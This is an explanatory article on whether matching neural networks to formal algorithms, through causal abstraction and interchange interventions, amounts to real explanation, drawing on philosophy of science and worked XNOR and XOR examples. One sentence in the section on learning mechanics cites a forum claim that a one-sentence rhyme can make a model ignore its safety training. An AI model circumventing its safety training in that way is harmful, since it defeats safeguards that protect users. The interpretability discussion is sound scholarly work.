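# Whether formal correspondence explanations of neural networks count as genuine explanations

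## What is a formal correspondence explanation?

A formal correspondence explanation accounts for what a neural network does by matching the network to a formal object, such as an algorithm, an automaton, an equation or a geometric shape. Someone who offers such an explanation claims that the network and the object correspond in some stated respect, but does not say how the network's parts produce the behaviour. The phrase is a descriptive name rather than an established term, and researchers make these claims under many headings. They have made them about how language models do arithmetic, how language models pick up a task from examples in a prompt, and how a model trained on the board game Othello keeps track of the board.

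### Knowing every weight

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The units are arranged in layers. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the outputs of the last layer are the network's answer. The units' outputs for a given input are called activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector. The weights usually start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's answers on a large set of examples are close to the correct ones.

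Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, and can also stop the network halfway, change any number in it and see what follows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and can move each atom at will. Such a physicist might still have no idea why it rains. The weights likewise describe the network completely but leave their reader puzzled. Running the network on a new input shows what it does with that input, but not why. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that the low-level causal facts about a network are all available already but fail to convey the principles behind its behaviour.

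Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 to identify what is missing from our understanding of neural networks. One can describe an information-processing machine by the goal of its computation, the algorithm it follows, or the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers can inspect nearly everything about a neural network's implementation, but they don't know its algorithm. Matching the network to a known algorithm looks like a way to find it.

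### What one can match

A formal correspondence is a map from a network's states, outputs or equations to a formal object that preserves stated relations between them. It need not preserve any others. A map of an underground railway, for example, preserves the order of the stations on each line but not the distances between them, so it misleads only people who use it to measure distance. It is easier to make this kind of mistake with networks, because a correspondence can match at least four different things.

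In the weakest kind of formal correspondence, an algorithm and a network only have to give the same output for every input in some set. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that any behaviour can be described this way, using just two variables, an input and an output that depends on it. They give the example of LIME, a popular method that fits a small, readable model to a large network's outputs near one input. Two networks that behave alike receive the same LIME explanation, however much they differ inside. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that one of two networks with identical outputs may rely on features that hold up in new situations while the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

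A stricter kind of correspondence also covers internal states. The map assigns activation vectors, or whole regions of them, to states of the formal object. If the algorithm goes from state s1 to state s2, then a network in a condition that maps to s1 must go on to one that maps to s2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this condition to Hilary Putnam, who proposed it in the 1960s as an account of what it takes for any physical system to compute. In the 1990s researchers applied much the same idea to recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time. They extracted finite automata from the networks, which are machines with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Claims that a model's activations lie on a circle or some other shape are also about internal states. The shape is the formal object, and the map usually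 preserves nearness or order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat agreement between internal states as the real test of an explanation. They consider an explanation faithful to a network when its intermediate steps match the activations layer by layer, and agreement in the final answer is not enough.

One can also require that the match hold under intervention. In an intervention, a researcher sets part of a system to a chosen value and observes what changes downstream. Suppose the researcher does this to the network and makes the corresponding change to the algorithm. If the two still end up in corresponding states, the match covers how the network would behave under that change as well as how it behaves normally.

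Matches between equations are different because they are proved mathematically. A mathematician takes the equations that define a type of network and adds assumptions, for example that a layer lacks its usual nonlinear rule or that the weights have a certain form. The mathematician then proves that the resulting equations are identical to those of a known procedure, such as a method for fitting a line to data. The result is as certain as any theorem, but only for networks that satisfy the assumptions. The proof doesn't show whether a given trained network satisfies them, which has to be tested empirically.

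A mechanistic explanation would add which parts do what and how their organisation produces the behaviour. If the correspondence is a curve that fits a patient's pulse, the mechanistic explanation would describe the heart's chambers and valves and the order in which they contract and close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes what was arguably the first definition of a mechanism, from Stuart Glennan in 1996, which requires parts that interact according to direct causal laws. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) prefer a later definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce or maintain a phenomenon. They think the main advantage of a mechanistic explanation is that someone who knows which components are responsible for a behaviour also knows where to intervene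 to change it.

### Causal abstraction

The most fully worked-out way of matching a network to an algorithm under intervention is causal abstraction. It relates two causal models, where a causal model is a list of variables together with a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network is such a model, with its units as the variables, and so is an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the detailed model L, for low-level, and the simple one H, for high-level. Two maps connect them. The map τ translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and the map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

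τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into a state of the algorithm. One can also translate the intervention first, make it on the algorithm, and run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same state.

The simplest version is what Geiger, Harding and Icard call constructive abstraction. Each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of units in the network, the groups don't overlap, and units outside the groups are ignored. The choice of groups, together with a rule for translating each group's values into values of the matching variable, determines τ and ω.

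The usual way to test such a claim is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's state on one input, the base, with the state it has on another, the source. Using values from a real run has a practical advantage over inventing them, because the units then hold only values that they take on some input, and the map gives those values a definite interpretation.

Researchers disagree about what sort of explanation causal abstraction provides. It is defined as a map between states, which makes it a formal correspondence. But checking it requires intervening on the network, and the constructive version ties each variable to particular units, which is much of what advocates of mechanistic explanation want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a philosophical forerunner, David Chalmers's account of computation from the 1990s. Chalmers required that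 a computing system's states cause one another in the right pattern, and that each component of the formal description have its own physical component. Together these requirements go some way towards mechanistic explanation.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues go further and present causal abstraction as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanisms inside neural networks. Barez and colleagues call causal abstraction "arguably mechanistic" but mostly set it aside because they think it needs a different theoretical framework. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes vacuous unless researchers limit which maps they allow. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Williams and colleagues note that some philosophers defend explanations that are causal but not mechanistic, and that much depends on how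 broadly one uses "mechanism".

### Three gates and a small network

The task comes from comparative psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects, each either matched or mismatched, and has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. The answer is "same" for two diamonds next to two stars, because both pairs are matched. It is also "same" for a diamond and a square next to a star and a circle, because both pairs are mismatched. According to the studies that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task and pigeons have not. Some psychologists thought the task required a mind that handles symbols, and doubted that a neural network could learn it in a way that carries over to new objects.

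In the smallest version, each of the four objects, x1, x2, x3 and x4, is a 0 or a 1. The obvious algorithm uses three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 otherwise. Gate 1 compares x1 with x2, gate 2 compares x3 with x4, and gate 3 compares those two results. A 1 from gate 3 means "same".

The network is a simplified form of one that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand. Its first layer has four ReLU units, which compute x1−x2, x2−x1, x3−x4 and x4−x3 and turn any negative result into 0. At most one of the first two units can be above 0, so their sum is the distance between x1 and x2, p=|x1−x2|. The other two units add up to q=|x3−x4|. In the second layer, one unit computes p−q and another computes q−p, again turning negatives into 0. The output unit adds them to get |p−q|, and an output of 0 means "same". Eight of the network's 26 weights are 0, and the rest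 are 1 or −1.

We can match the network to the algorithm by taking the value of gate 1 from the first pair of units. The gate's value is 1 if p is 0, and 0 otherwise. The other pair gives the value of gate 2 in the same way, and the output gives the value of gate 3, which is 1 when the output is 0. The two units in the second layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

Now suppose the base input is (1,1,0,1) and the source is (1,0,0,0). In the base, the first pair matches and the second does not, so p is 0, q is 1, and the output is 1, "different". In the source, p is 1, q is 0, and the output is also 1. If we run the network on the base again but hold the two units for p at their source values, it computes |1−1| and outputs 0, "same". This is the result we would predict from the gates. Forcing gate 1 from 1 to 0 makes it agree with gate 2, so gate 3 switches to 1, which means "same".

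| Run | p | q | Network's output | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 1, "different" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1, "different" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with p from the source | 1 | 1 | 0, "same" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither input produces the answer "same" by itself, so the swap cannot have worked by copying the source's answer. For any input made of 0s and 1s, p is 1 minus the value of gate 1, q is 1 minus the value of gate 2, and the network outputs 0 exactly when p and q agree. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source. Swapping either p or q for each choice gives 512 interventions, and all of them come out as the algorithm predicts.

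A rival algorithm shows more clearly what the swaps contribute. It also has three XNOR gates, but it compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4 before comparing the results. On 0s and 1s it always gives the same output as the original circuit, because both return 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the inputs is even. But it is wrong about the inside of this network. All four first-layer units are 0 on both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0), while the rival's first gate is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so no map from those units could recover the gate's value.

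Suppose someone now adds spare units that do compute |x1−x3| and |x2−x4|, but connects them to nothing further along. The values of the rival algorithm's gates can then be read from the network's internal states, and the outputs still agree, so a researcher who only observed the network would have no reason to reject the rival. An interchange intervention would provide a reason by running the network on a base input while giving the spare units for one of the rival's gates the values they take on a source input. This never changes the network's output, but the same swap in the rival algorithm would change its answer for half of all choices of base and source.

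### Scoring an imperfect match

Large trained networks seldom match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. It is 100 per cent for the original circuit and 50 per cent for the rival with its spare units. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement between the network's outputs and the algorithm's.

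The measure uses only the final answer after each swap, as its definition in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states. The score also depends on which swaps researchers tried. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

The small network, for example, makes mistakes once an object may also be a 2. On the input (0,1,0,2) both pairs are mismatched and the right answer is "same", but p is 1, q is 2, and the network outputs 1, "different". (The original network by Geiger, Harding and Icard has extra terms in its output that prevent this.) Over all choices of base and source with the values 0, 1 and 2, the interchange intervention accuracy is 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The match fails exactly when p and q are both above 0 and unequal, and knowing this is more useful than the 80 per cent figure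 for deciding when to rely on the three gates. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) criticises the measure in general because its single summary does not show how the failures are spread over the inputs.

Finding a match is also harder in a trained network than in a hand-built one. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that no group of units in a network trained on the pairs task corresponded to a gate. They found a match only after rotating the coordinates that describe a layer's activations. A function that re-expresses activations in this way is called an alignment map. The more freedom researchers have in choosing this function, the less they learn from a successful match.

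Everything about the swaps follows from the 26 weights, so a patient reader could have derived it without the match. The match picks out which of the many derivable facts to attend to. The network's answer depends on the first pair only through a single yes-or-no value, and two particular units carry that value. This is more useful in the trained network, where, according to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether the network implements the algorithm at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that for one fixed behaviour of one network it is hard to see what further causal explanation anyone could demand. They also think that people hardly ever want only that, because they want to know what the network will do with inputs that nobody has tried, such as a 2. The match also leaves out how the network compares x1 with x2. The two units that stand for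 gate 1 do this by subtracting in both directions and discarding whatever falls below 0, and the circuit doesn't include these subtractions. It is an open question whether someone who knows only the circuit has an explanation of the network or a correct description that still needs one.

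## Must an explanation describe a mechanism?

Whether knowing only the three gates is enough to explain the pairs network depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, mostly with examples from physics, biology and neuroscience.

### Flagpoles and shadows

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and a description of the circumstances. This is their covering-law model. Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole's height h, the shadow's length l and the sun's angle θ satisfy tan θ = h/l. The shadow must therefore be 10 metres long, and this deduction seems to be a good explanation of its length.

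But one can also solve the same equation for h. The angle and a 10-metre shadow imply that the pole is 10 metres tall, but nobody thinks the pole is that tall because of its shadow. In *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, Craver and Povich (2017) credit this example to Sylvain Bromberger and take it to show that the covering-law model confuses explaining something with having a reason to believe it. A fossil is a good reason to believe that Archaeopteryx existed, but it doesn't explain why the animal existed.

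The covering-law model is also too permissive to help much with neural networks. Anyone who has the weights can deduce every output, so on this model the weights and some arithmetic would come close to explaining everything the network does.

James Woodward's interventionism (2003) gets the direction of explanation right. On this view, one thing explains another if intervening on the first would change the second. A good explanation therefore lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Sawing 2 metres off the pole shortens the shadow to 8 metres, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. Interchange interventions apply the same idea inside a network. But Woodward doesn't require an explanation to list a system's parts, as long as the relation between the two quantities holds when someone intervenes.

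### The demand for parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if one can plausibly map the model onto the mechanism responsible. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, or to their activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between the components.

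One of their test cases is a model of finger-wagging. People can wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, but only slowly. As they speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images of each other. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz captured this in one equation:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here φ is 0 degrees when the fingers mirror each other and 180 degrees when they move in parallel. The parallel pattern is stable only while b/a is greater than 1/4, and this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The mirror-image pattern is stable at every speed, so the fingers switch only from parallel to mirror-image movement. Kaplan and Craver classify the model as a description, because a and b don't stand for anything in the nerves or muscles.

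This is about as pure a formal correspondence as one could find, and it fares better by Woodward's standard. An experimenter can change the pattern by changing the speed, so we can use the equation to answer at least some questions about what would happen if things were different. We can't use it to work out what would happen if someone cut a nerve.

Kaplan and Craver's critics mostly use cases where many different systems behave alike. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a computer model of a fluid in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few simple rules. No real fluid works like this, but when averaged over many grid points, the particles flow through a pipe much as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice think the flow is explained by a separate mathematical demonstration that most of a fluid's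 details make no difference to its large-scale flow, rather than by the model's resemblance to water's mechanism. They call this a minimal model explanation.

Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, applies this account to neurons. Neurons with different molecular make-up can respond to a rising current in the same way, and one can show mathematically that their equations all reduce to a single simple model. Ross argues that the mechanist framework can't accommodate this explanation, and also objects to Kaplan and Craver's further claim that a model explains more as it includes more of the relevant mechanistic detail. Adding the ion channels of any one neuron doesn't help explain why such different neurons behave alike.

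In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) makes a related case for computational explanation in neuroscience. Many neurons seem to perform normalisation, which means they divide their input by the summed activity of their neighbours. Different brain areas may do this by different biological means. Chirimuuta thinks we can still explain why they do it, by showing that normalisation encodes information efficiently when signals vary greatly in strength.

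I find these examples convincing, but only for some questions.

Formal correspondence explanations show why many systems share a behaviour, and the details of any one system are irrelevant for that purpose. Someone who asks how a particular neuron divides its response by its neighbours' activity still needs to know about that neuron's parts.

### Knots, networks and quantum theory

Lange (2013) argues in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* that some explanations of physical facts aren't causal. For example, a mother with 23 strawberries and three children fails to share the strawberries equally without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Similarly, nobody has ever untied a trefoil knot without cutting it, because in three dimensions a trefoil knot is mathematically distinct from an unknotted loop.

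The bridges of Königsberg are the best-known example of an explanation that doesn't describe a mechanism. In 1735 the town had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Whenever a walker passes through an area, they use one bridge to enter and another to leave. So every area must have an even number of bridges, except possibly the areas where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg one area had five bridges and the other three had three each, which made the walk impossible.

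These cases differ from ordinary explanations that use mathematics. Physicists need an integral to derive the electric field around a charged wire, but Lange doesn't count that explanation as distinctively mathematical, because it still depends on the charges causing the field. Leaving out causes isn't enough either, since many causal explanations cite none, as when we explain a body's steady motion by the absence of forces. Lange's criterion is the kind of necessity involved. No change in the causal laws would help anyone untie a trefoil knot, whereas people who failed for causal reasons, because the knot was too tight or the rope too hot to touch, might have succeeded under other causal laws.

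Philippe Huneman and Daniel Kostić have developed a related account for networks of all kinds, including food webs, brains and groups of friends. They call an explanation topological if it relies on the pattern of connections. A disease, for instance, spreads quickly through a population in which a few long-range acquaintances link otherwise separate circles. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, sets out Kostić's conditions for saying that a's being F explains why b is G:

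- a is F, where F is a topological property.
- b is G, where G is an empirical property.
- If a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G.
- That a is F answers the question why b is G.

The third condition matters most because it rules out mere correlations. In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostić and Khalifa (2023) accept that some topological explanations are also mechanistic, but argue that scientific practice doesn't require all of them to be.

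The philosophical idea closest to formal correspondence explanation comes from quantum theory. R.I.G. Hughes, and later Clifton (1998) in *Scientific Explanation in Quantum Theory*, defended what they called structural explanation. A structural explanation presents a mathematical model of part of the world and shows that some feature of the model corresponds to the fact being explained. It does not describe a process that brings the fact about.

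Dorato and Felline (2010), in *Scientific Explanation and Scientific Structuralism*, discuss several cases, including Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, according to which a particle's position and momentum can't both be sharply defined. In quantum theory, a wave function describes the particle's possible positions, and its Fourier transform, which breaks the wave function down into pure waves, describes the possible momenta. A narrow function always has a wide transform, for the same reason that a very short click has no definite pitch. The uncertainty relation corresponds to this mathematical fact. Dorato and Felline think the explanation benefits from relying only on the theory's formal properties, because physicists disagree about what the theory means physically.

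In *Mechanisms meet structural explanation*, Felline argues that some facts of fundamental physics have a structural explanation but no mechanism behind them. This defence is hard to transfer to neural networks, because every output of a network comes from a process whose steps researchers can inspect. A defence of structural explanations of networks must therefore show that they are worth having even though a mechanism exists. The quantum formalism has also passed a century of experimental tests, whereas a researcher who matches a network to an algorithm has often picked the algorithm with that network in mind.

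### Running the explanations backwards

Craver and Povich object that Lange's examples have the same defect as the covering-law model. If Mary has shared her strawberries equally among her three children, she didn't have 23, since 3 doesn't divide 23. If Terry has untied his shoelace, it didn't contain a trefoil knot. If Marta has crossed every bridge of a town exactly once, then either none or two of its areas have an odd number of bridges. These arguments use the same mathematics as the originals, and their conclusions follow just as necessarily. But the town has its layout because of the people who built the bridges, not because of Marta's walk.

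These reversals are easy to produce by the method Povich gives in *A conventionalist account of distinctively mathematical explanation*, which is to swap the empirical premise with the fact to be explained and negate both. Craver and Povich conclude that necessity alone can't be what makes the originals explanatory. Something about the world must supply the direction of explanation, such as the fact that the children's portions come from the pile.

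Craver and Povich also turn the flagpole into a distinctively mathematical explanation. If we take for granted the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the straightness of light rays, the length of the shadow follows from trigonometry alone, by mathematical necessity. The same method would work on at least some mechanistic explanations. They still give mathematics a role in explanation, because they think every mechanism has to work within mathematical limits and a complete explanation includes those limits.

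Lange replied in 2018 that in a genuine explanation, people who ask the question already understand the empirical fact as part of the task. Having a trefoil knot in the shoelace is part of what it is to attempt this particular task. Povich (2020), in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, finds this idea too obscure to exclude the reversals without an arbitrary stipulation or a strong belief in real essences. After all, one can also ask why the shoelace that Terry untied has no trefoil knot, and that question already includes the untying.

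Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) argue that supposedly mathematical explanations are essentially causal. Lange (2025) replies in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations* that their objections fail, including the charge that his account would make every causal explanation involving mathematics distinctively mathematical.

Kostić's conditions exclude the reversed Königsberg case more simply. The layout of the bridges is a topological property and Marta's walk is not, so only the layout can count as the explanation. A critic could fairly call this a stipulation, but Woodward's approach gives a reason for it. Building a bridge changes which walks are possible, while the only way to change which walks are possible is to change the bridges or the rules. Kostić and Pincock (2026), in *Non-causal Explanations of Social and Biological Networks*, see two workable ways to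 handle direction in network explanations, one based on relations in the world and the other on the purposes of the people asking.

### Why one unit cannot compute XOR

A small network shows how much of this dispute matters in practice. An XOR gate, the opposite of an XNOR gate, outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A threshold unit, one of the simplest artificial neurons, multiplies its inputs x1 and x2 by weights w1 and w2 and adds a constant b. It outputs 1 if the total is above 0 and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, the unit would have to meet four conditions at once.

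| x1 | x2 | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b > −b. Since b is at most 0, −b is at least 0, and w1 + w2 + b is therefore above 0. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

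This can also be shown geometrically, with the four inputs at the corners of a square. The unit's total at the centre is the average of its totals at any two opposite corners. One pair of opposite corners needs totals above 0 and the other needs totals of 0 or less, so the total at the centre would have to be both above 0 and not above 0, which is impossible.

Suppose an engineer trains a thousand of these units from different starting weights, and every one gets at least one of the four inputs wrong. The engineer could explain why a unit with w1 = w2 = 1 and b = −0.5 fails on (1,1), while one with w1 = 1, w2 = −1 and b = −0.5 fails on (0,1), by tracing how each reached its final weights. But a thousand such histories would not show whether the next unit could succeed. The four inequalities show that no unit can, without any information about training or the weights of any particular unit.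 It would be strange to deny that they explain why every unit fails.

It is less clear that they do so without describing a mechanism. The symbols w1, w2 and b stand for parts of the unit, and the inequalities depend on what the unit does with those parts. If the unit instead output 1 only when its total lay between 0.5 and 1.5, it could compute XOR with both weights at 1 and b at 0. So the proof arguably passes Kaplan and Craver's test. Its description of the mechanism is very sparse and leaves out everything that makes no difference to the result, but Kaplan and Craver can accept this because they ask only for relevant detail.

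The example also shows a problem with applying Lange's criterion to networks. A network is a mathematical function, so once we treat its weights as part of the question, each of its outputs follows with mathematical necessity, even the outputs that puzzle everyone. Necessity therefore does not distinguish good explanations of networks from bad ones. The XOR proof is better than a calculation from known weights because it holds for all weights.

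We can also use the XOR proof to reason backwards. If a sealed device computes XOR, it isn't a single threshold unit. That is useful evidence about what is inside, but it doesn't explain why the device has its parts, unless its designer added a second unit because one can't compute XOR.

Most importantly, the proof explains a failure. Researchers usually match a network to an algorithm to explain a success, and impossibility proofs help much less with that. For example, a network with two threshold units feeding a third can compute XOR in more than one way. One unit could detect whether at least one input is 1 and the other whether both are, with the third subtracting the second result from the first. Or one unit could detect whether x1 is larger and the other whether x2 is larger, with the third checking whether either is on. The proof shows that a single unit is not enough, but to find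 out which of these methods a given network uses, researchers have to examine its internals.

### Looking for mechanisms in trained networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, the explanations must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace how causes lead to effects, and be open to refutation by evidence. The XOR proof would presumably fall outside the field, since it traces no causes in any particular network. But a definition of the field doesn't show that other kinds of explanation fail.

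Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the form of its internal computations, and that researchers can extract it. This assumes that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and acknowledge that it is a conjecture. They also say that a short description is not necessarily an explanation. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

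Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, defend the search for mechanisms on practical grounds. They think researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms, by working out which components do what and how they work together. One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain the mistake, because that leaves open why the model relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

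The CLIP case is good evidence that knowing a network's parts can help people anticipate its failures, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is necessary. The XOR proof also lets people predict a failure, and with more certainty.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes the mechanistic method in three steps that philosophers have taken from biology. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler operations, find the components that carry out each operation, and recombine the components in a working model. Rabiza's example is 2021 work on the image classifier InceptionV1 by Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied units that detect curves, worked out the algorithm the units follow, and then began building the same algorithm into a new network from scratch. Rebuilding a part is a demanding test because any step the researchers have misunderstood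 is likely to make the new part behave differently.

### Topology in trained networks

Rabiza also defends topological explanation, in the article that sets out Kostić's conditions, and sees the two approaches as complementary. The article's argument begins with a problem closely related to XOR, taken from a 2014 essay by Christopher Olah. The inputs are numbers on a line. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B has two pieces, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with only one unit in each hidden layer can't separate the classes, however many layers it has. Each unit's output steadily rises or falls as its input grows, so the output of the whole chain does too, and no cut-off can separate the middle of the line from both ends. Two units in a layer are enough if one switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, because an input then belongs to class A if only the first is on.

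Rabiza applies Kostić's conditions and concludes that the number of hidden units explains the failure. This seems right, but Rabiza states in the third condition that the network *would* classify the data accurately with two or more hidden units. The mathematics shows only that it *could*, since training may not find suitable weights. Rabiza also accepts that the topology and the causal structure coincide in such a small network, so a mechanist could count the example as a mechanistic explanation too.

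Rabiza finds that much of the published work on larger networks falls short of Kostić's third condition. Ciprian Corneanu and colleagues, for example, used the shape of the correlations between an image classifier's units to predict its accuracy on new data, with errors of between 4.6 and 8.45 per cent. But they didn't change the shape to see whether accuracy changed with it.

Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson and Gunnar Carlsson noticed that the small filters in the first layer of image networks tend to form a loop, in which neighbouring filters detect edges at slightly different angles. They then trained networks on handwritten digits with the first layer either fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or free to learn. The networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the others on photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had seen in training. This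 shows that putting the loop in helps, but nobody tested what happens when one removes it from a network that has already learned it.

Rabiza therefore calls most of these cases candidate explanations. The stronger ones rest either on a mathematical proof or on an intervention.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a theory that they call learning mechanics. The name refers to mechanics in physics, not to mechanisms in Kaplan and Craver's sense. The theory treats training as a kind of motion. A network's weights are the coordinates of a point θ, and each step of training moves the point so as to reduce the loss L, a measure of the network's error:

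θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, controls the size of the step. Researchers know this equation exactly and can measure everything in it, but working out what it leads to is hard when there are billions of weights. Simon and colleagues hope to work this out for broad statistical features of a network rather than for each weight, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. They want the theory to start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and have explicitly stated limits.

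Simon and colleagues cite one result that is already useful to engineers. With the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. By studying what happens as the width goes to infinity, theorists found a way to rescale the settings so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can now tune the learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues add that the theory doesn't fully account for how well this works at realistic widths.

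Simon and colleagues also collect cases in which very different networks end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Batterman and Rice's minimal models are meant to explain this sort of fact, since the architectural details seem to make little difference. Simon and colleagues caution that some of the apparent similarity between networks' internal states depends on how one measures it.

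Learning mechanics would mostly answer a different question from the one mechanists ask. It might explain why training tends to produce networks of a certain kind, but not which parts of a particular language model add two numbers. Simon and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and their own project to physics, and they expect each to need the other. For example, many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and a theory of training could show when that assumption holds.

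*Interpretability through two lenses*, a forum post, also calls for physics-style principles. One commenter reasonably objects that if a one-sentence rhyme can get a model to ignore its safety training, a quantity averaged over millions of weights is unlikely to reveal the problem. The commenter also thinks a variable is valuable only if people can use it to steer the model predictably and with little effort, which is close to Woodward's standard.

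### Critics of the search for mechanisms

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends putting fewer resources into the search for mechanisms, partly because of the field's record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 the company gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method for splitting a network's activations into interpretable pieces, after disappointing results.

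The commentary's remaining argument is about complexity. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and the weights of a large model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, then according to the commentary, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. This is a reasonable argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. The XOR proof, for example, covers infinitely many units in a few lines because it concerns only one fact about them.

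The commentary's point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Short explanations tend to leave out exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. The simplified pairs network is a small example, since the three gates describe it perfectly only when no object can be a 2.

As an alternative, AI Frontiers favours representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity spread across many units and strengthen or weaken them to change what the model does. But Kästner and Crook explicitly allow such patterns as components in a mechanistic explanation. On their broad definition, a researcher who finds a pattern, changes it and observes the effect on behaviour has begun to describe a mechanism, though its parts are much larger than single neurons.

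## Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Interchange interventions ruled out the rival circuit in the small pairs network because the researcher had already fixed which units stood for which gate. If researchers were free to choose any translation between a network's states and an algorithm's, they could also make the rival pass the test. Philosophers found this problem in theories of computation decades before anyone tried to match algorithms to neural networks.

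### Rocks and walls

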